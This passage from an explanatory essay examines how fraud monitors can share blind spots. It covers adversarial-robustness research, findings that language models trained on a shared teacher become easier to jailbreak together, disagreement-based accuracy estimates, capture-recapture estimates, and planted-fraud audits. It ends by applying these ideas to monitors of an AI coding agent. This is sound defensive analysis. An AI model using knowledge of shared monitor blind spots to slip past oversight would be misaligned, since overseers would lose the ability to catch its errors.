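Other researchers tried to build diversity into training. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) trains members to spread their probability differently over the labels they don't choose. Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS) pushes the members' gradients in different directions. A gradient shows how small changes to a picture would raise a member's error, so a change that fools one member should be less likely to fool another. DVERGE is meant to give members different fragile features, which are patterns that help a model classify pictures but that small changes can disrupt.

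Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, a preprint, compared these methods with one of their own on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. AutoAttack, the harder test, combines several methods of attack:

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under one standard attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
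| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| The preprint's own method | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

ADP and TRS look equally good under the single attack, but ADP loses ten points under AutoAttack and TRS loses fewer than seven. The preprint's own method still gets almost half the pictures wrong. While training one member, it gives extra weight to pictures on which the other members differ in how confident they are in the right label.

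The table doesn't show how much diversity contributes to robustness, because all four methods also trained on adversarial examples, which makes even a single model more robust. The training procedures also differed. For example, ADP's members shared one optimiser, while DVERGE's had one each. *Two is Better than One* (2025) used the ADP and DVERGE training terms in the same compact ensemble, and switching between them changed results by less than two points. Much of the eight-point gap between ADP and DVERGE under AutoAttack may therefore come from other differences in training.

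*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) studied attacks and changing data together. Including adversarial examples from a wider range of attacks and models in training made detectors more robust, but did not fully make up for differences between the training and test data.

### How many inputs it takes to fool a whole pool

In the preprint *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose counting how many different crafted inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. Their score is this count divided by the number of models. For a pool of 20 models, the score is 1/20 if one input fools them all and 1 if each model needs its own input. Finding the smallest set of inputs is impractical for large pools, so they estimate its size with a search that can overstate it.

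The first experiment compared three pools of handwritten-digit classifiers. Models in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, those in the second also differed in training settings and data, and those in the third also differed in architecture. The third pool clearly scored highest, especially when the attacker could make only small changes.

Some of that advantage may come from models that are individually harder to fool. The third pool was also the most accurate (99.2% on average, compared with 98.0% for the first). A pool scores 1 if no set of inputs fools enough of its models, so identical models that nobody could fool would look perfectly diverse.

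The second experiment handles this problem better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 models from the most varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. Afterwards, an attacker needed far fewer different inputs to fool 85% of the pool. Each model on its own was about as hard to fool as before, so testing the models one at a time would not have revealed the change.

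They then fine-tuned language models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and after that on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of different inputs needed to get a harmful answer from every model in a pool:

| Pool | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
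| Eight models from five providers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

These results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning can also weaken each model separately. In a third pool, of ten small models, the score for fooling 85% of the models fell by 15.0%, and individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Fine-tuning each model on a different teacher would show how much of the fall comes from sharing a teacher. A bank still has good reason to ask two vendors whether they trained their monitors on the same large model's answers.

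### What disagreement reveals without labels

When conditions change, the bank can track disagreement on new payments before their true labels arrive. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from this disagreement.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) gives conditions under which the average error rate of networks trained in the same way equals their average rate of disagreement. Suppose such networks classify payments as fraud or not, and are always right on 90% of them but guess at random on the other 10%. Each network is wrong on 5% of payments, and any two disagree on 5%. But if every network is confidently wrong on that 10%, the error rate is 10% and they never disagree.

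The equality holds if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, so that, for example, payments that 70% of the networks call fraudulent are fraudulent 70% of the time. For yes-or-no decisions, the earlier formula for disagreement implies that two models with error rate p disagree at rate p only if they share half of their errors. To rely on the equality, the bank would therefore have to assume the overlap it wants to measure.

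Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration gets worse as members disagree more, which is when the bank most needs the estimate. They also pointed out that checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoid the calibration requirement by comparing many networks:

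1. For every pair of networks, measure how often the two agree on familiar data and how often they agree on new data.
2. Convert these percentages to points on a bell curve and check whether the pairs lie close to a straight line.
3. If they do, use the same line to convert each network's known accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the new data.

For satellite images from new times and regions, for example, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. An accuracy of 60% on familiar images corresponds to 0.253 on the bell curve. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.121, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 54.8%. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 53.1%.

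In the main comparison, the pattern held on eight datasets. The average error was below two percentage points on six of them and 3.9 points on the worst. On two datasets where the pattern did not hold, the error was about five points. Baek and colleagues don't claim the pattern is universal, and the matching lines appeared only for neural networks.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this approach and nine others on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance:

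| New data | Correlation for the agreement method |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected like the originals (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Artificially corrupted pictures (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.991 |
| Photographs selected because a strong model got them wrong (ImageNet-A) | 0.197 |
| Blond men, in a test for blond hair (CelebA) | 0.162 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill (CheXpert) | −0.530 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | −0.637 |

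In the last two rows, the method tended to rank worse models above better ones. Yu and colleagues blame misleading cues for the failures on particular groups of people. Most blond people in the CelebA training pictures are women, so the models learned to treat being male as a sign of other hair colours and confidently misclassified blond men. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes the same mechanism, in which a shared misleading cue makes errors dependent and raises agreement.

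As a check, Yu and colleagues tested groups without a strong misleading cue in another dataset and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.92. But the CelebA test group had only 180 pictures, and misleading cues may not explain the failure on tissue images. The ImageNet-A result is the most worrying for a bank because fraudsters also select cases that a strong model gets wrong.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, in general, finding a model's accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best possible model. Any method for doing so must therefore rely on assumptions about how the data changed.

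Disagreement can be more useful for choosing individual cases to review. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026, preprint) describes a method in which one language model answers a question and a second calculates how likely it considers each token (a word or part of a word) in that answer. The surprise score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, and a high score suggests a wrong answer. For example, if the second model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the score is 10.

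On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this score ranked a wrong answer above a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's uncertainty. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and on some trivia questions the first model's uncertainty worked better. Having the second model write its own answer detected more errors, but took ten to a hundred times as much compute. The score can't detect an error that is equally probable under both models.

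### Cases that every monitor misses

The bank can investigate a payment if either monitor flags it. A fraud that both monitors miss looks like any legitimate payment in the log, so the bank may never learn about it unless a cardholder complains.

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate such hidden cases. Ecologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many of a second catch already have tags. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies the method to two inspectors, using the number of defects that only the first found, only the second found, and both found. If the two catches are independent, the estimated total is:

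total = (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both

Monitors A and B from the earlier table catch 900 and 880 of 1,000 frauds, with 840 in common, so together they catch 940 and miss 60. The estimated total is 900 × 880 / 840, or about 943 frauds, so the bank would conclude that about 3 got past both monitors.

The estimate is wrong because it assumes that B catches the same share of the frauds A misses as of the frauds A catches. B caught 93% of the frauds A caught, plus 40 that A missed. If those 40 were also 93% of A's misses, A would have missed about 43 frauds, and both would have missed 3. A actually missed 100, of which B caught 40%, so both missed 60.

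The log can't reveal this, because the same 940 catches are consistent with any amount of dependence. The bank can calculate the number of joint misses for different assumptions about how much a miss by B raises A's odds of a miss:

| Increase in A's odds of a miss when B misses | Estimated frauds that both miss |
|---|---|
| None (independence) | 3 |
| 5 times | 14 |
| 21 times (the true figure) | 60 |
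| 50 times | 143 |

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes the same problem in counts of medical cases, where independence is often doubtful and wrongly assuming it biases the total. An earlier labelled test could supply the factor of 21, but only if the dependence between the monitors hasn't changed since.

*A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) uses Chao92, an estimator that makes different assumptions, to estimate how many errors remain undetected in a dataset. Chao92 estimates the total number of errors by dividing the number found by 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number found exactly once. If n is the total number of detections, this gives 56 hidden frauds for A and B, which is close to the truth only by luck. For two independent monitors with the same catch rates, it would give 122 when the true number is 12.

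### Planted cases, audits and repeated tests

To measure what both monitors miss, the bank needs cases whose true labels don't depend on the monitors. One source is planted frauds, which staff create and send through the live system without moving real money. If 1,000 planted frauds resembled the earlier test set, about 60 would get past both A and B, and the bank would know about each of those misses. It should plant enough frauds of each type to estimate a joint miss rate for that type, and keep adding new designs. Planted frauds cover only the tricks their designers thought of, and if a language model writes them, they may leave out the same kinds of fraud that the monitors miss.

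Random audits of unflagged payments can find tricks that nobody thought of, but they require checking many payments when fraud is rare. Suppose the bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and 60 get past both monitors. An audit of 10,000 unflagged payments would more likely than not find none of the 60. Under the rule for zero observed events, that result would still be consistent with nearly 300 missed frauds. Investigators would have to check roughly 160,000 unflagged payments to find about ten.

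The bank can use its investigators' time better by checking large payments and those with scores just below the threshold more often. When it estimates the total, it must then weight each checked payment by one divided by its chance of selection. Every unflagged payment needs some chance of selection, because frauds in a shared blind spot may get very low scores from both monitors.

The bank also needs to repeat its tests whenever a monitor changes, including its prompt, threshold or data feed. Suppose B's vendor releases an update trained on A's decisions. B still misses 120 of the 1,000 test frauds, but these now include 90 of A's 100 misses instead of 60. The number of frauds that both monitors miss has risen by 50%, although neither monitor's own miss rate has changed.

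Counting disagreements on live payments probably wouldn't reveal this. Among the 1,000 frauds in a million payments, the number of disagreements would fall from 100 to 40. But if each monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest payments, independently of the other, the monitors would also disagree on about 39,000 honest payments, and ordinary variation in that number would hide the change. Running the old and new versions of B on the same labelled frauds would reveal it.

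When the watched system changes, engineers need to test the monitors on new cases as well as repeat the old test. For example, a new version of an AI coding agent may stop making the mistakes in the old test set and start making others. Rerunning the old cases shows whether the monitors have changed, but engineers need labelled examples of the new agent's mistakes to estimate how many the panel will miss.
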